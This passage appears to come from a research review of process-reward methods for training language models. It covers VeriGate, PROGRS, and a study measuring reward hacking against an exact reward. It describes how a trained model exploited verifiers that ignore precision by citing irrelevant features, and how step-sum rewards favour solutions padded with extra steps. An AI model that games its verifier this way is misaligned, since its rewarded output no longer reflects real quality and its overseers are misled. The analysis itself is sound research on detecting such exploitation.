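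VeriGate confines step scores to groups in which every answer is wrong. For each step it adds up the scores from that step to the end of the solution,

$$c_j = \sum_{k \ge j} r_k,$$

then subtracts the average of these sums over the whole group and divides by their standard deviation. A step thus gets credit for the steps it leads to. The next table gives the 1.5B model's accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks.

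| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Final answers, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only if all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Sums of later step scores, always | 21.7% |
| Sums of later step scores, only if all answers are wrong (VeriGate) | **27.8%** |

Restricting the step scores to all-wrong groups matters far more than the formula for combining them. With the restriction, even the product that ruined the model's accuracy becomes harmless. The remaining gains are modest. VeriGate beats GRPO by 3.0 points, but Dr. GRPO achieves more than half of that without step scores. For the 7B model, the gain is 1.6 points. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains. For the 7B model, a rise from 6.7% to 10% on AIME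 counts as a 50% gain in that average, though it means solving one more problem out of 30.

They prove that adding the same amount to all the sums in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. The policy model therefore gains nothing from a style that raises every sum equally. The proof doesn't cover padding a solution with extra steps. Suppose every step scores 0.9 and a group contains a three-step solution and a six-step one. The nine sums, one per step, average 2.7. The longer solution's sums average 0.45 above that and the shorter one's average 0.90 below it, so VeriGate favours the longer solution although its steps are no better. The restriction to all-wrong groups limits how often this can happen, but nothing else in those groups counts against padding.

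When all of a model's attempts at a problem are wrong, a known correct solution can provide a training signal without step scores. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* that GRPO could collapse on hard deduction tasks when early groups contained only wrong answers. They stabilized training by adding a correct derivation to every group, so the model always had a good example to compare with its own attempts. They could do this because they had generated the tasks and knew the derivations. Step scores are more useful where only the final answer is known.

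PROGRS uses step scores in every group but removes their general bias towards wrong solutions. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give each solution a process score $S$, based on the average of its step scores with a deduction for sharp fluctuations. For wrong solutions, they subtract the average score $\bar S_{\text{wrong}}$ of all wrong solutions in the group:

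$$A_i^{\text{final}} = A_i + \lambda \times \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

In one example, the model had to maximize an expression in four variables. It assumed without justification that all four were equal and got 3/4, when the correct maximum is about 0.81. The solution was fluent and had a process score of 0.736. Subtracting the average score of the wrong solutions in its group, 0.643, left a bonus of 0.093. If one of eight answers is right, each wrong solution starts with an advantage of −0.38, which the bonus won't outweigh unless $\lambda$ is above 4. If all eight are wrong, the starting advantage is zero, so the bonus still makes the fluent wrong solution more probable.

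The subtraction changes the expected update because it applies only to wrong solutions. Without it, training would make every wrong solution more probable, and so make wrong answers more probable overall. Removing this effect is a better reason for the subtraction than the one Rezaei Ravari and colleagues give, which is that it makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. Their claim would hold for a constant subtracted from the scores of all sampled solutions.

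With a 1.5B mathematics model and eight solutions per problem, PROGRS scored 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on AMC 2023. A final-answer baseline with 16 solutions per problem scored 69.7% and 52.0%. On AIME 2024, PROGRS was equally accurate without the subtraction.

### A test against an exact reward

Researchers usually can't compute how good each solution's reasoning is, so they rely on falling test scores or odd-looking solutions to infer that a model is exploiting its reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) introduces a task in which the quality of the reasoning can be computed. A set of rules allows or blocks a software agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to find every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision.

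The 4-billion-parameter policy model must explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (how fully the citations cover a minimal set of features), with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. In one case of reward exploitation, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so the harmonic mean was 0.55.

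The researchers trained the model with this reward and with imperfect verifiers (the programs or models that assign the reward), and recorded the exact score throughout. It was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Exact score after training | Updates without a learning signal, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
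| Checks only that the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.692 | 75 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | 0 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
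| Language model as judge | 0.865 | 26 |

The model exploited the two verifiers that ignore precision by citing irrelevant features. If three features guarantee a decision, those three and five irrelevant ones guarantee it too, so an extra citation can raise the reward but never lower it. A reward for valid steps has the same fault if it ignores whether the steps are needed. The verifier that checks only the decision was useless because the model almost always stated the right decision, so the rewards within nearly every group were equal.

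Verifiers that were wrong about the size of the reward but mostly right about which explanation was better did little harm. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured each verifier's selection error $s$, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. If $u$ is the share of updates with a learning signal, the loss in exact score was roughly

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta s u,$$

with $\beta = 1.81$ for verifiers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.5$, the loss is 0.18 for a generous verifier and 0.08 for a strict one. The likely reason is that a generous verifier rewards a bad habit that the model can learn, such as citing everything. A strict one mostly withholds reward from good explanations, which wastes training but doesn't lead the model anywhere in particular.

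This comparison measures the harm per ranking mistake that reaches the model, not the total harm. In the table, misreading 30% of features did as much total harm as ignoring precision because it caused more frequent ranking mistakes, which affected every update.

In ten further runs with other software and settings and two base models, the verifier that checks only for a guarantee lowered the score in all ten, but by 0.02 to 0.10 rather than the earlier 0.22. Generous verifiers again did more harm per ranking mistake, by a factor of 3.2. The 95% interval for that factor is 1.0 to 10.5, so the two kinds of verifier could be almost equally harmful.

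All of these runs use models of about 4 billion parameters on one family of tasks. The reward scores a set of cited reasons rather than the steps of a mathematical solution, where each step depends on those before it.

The padding model still cited nearly every feature when tested on real access policies it hadn't seen, but its overall score of 0.78 was the highest of all the models tested. Citing too many features lowered precision only slightly there and raised recall a lot, so the padding didn't show in the overall score.
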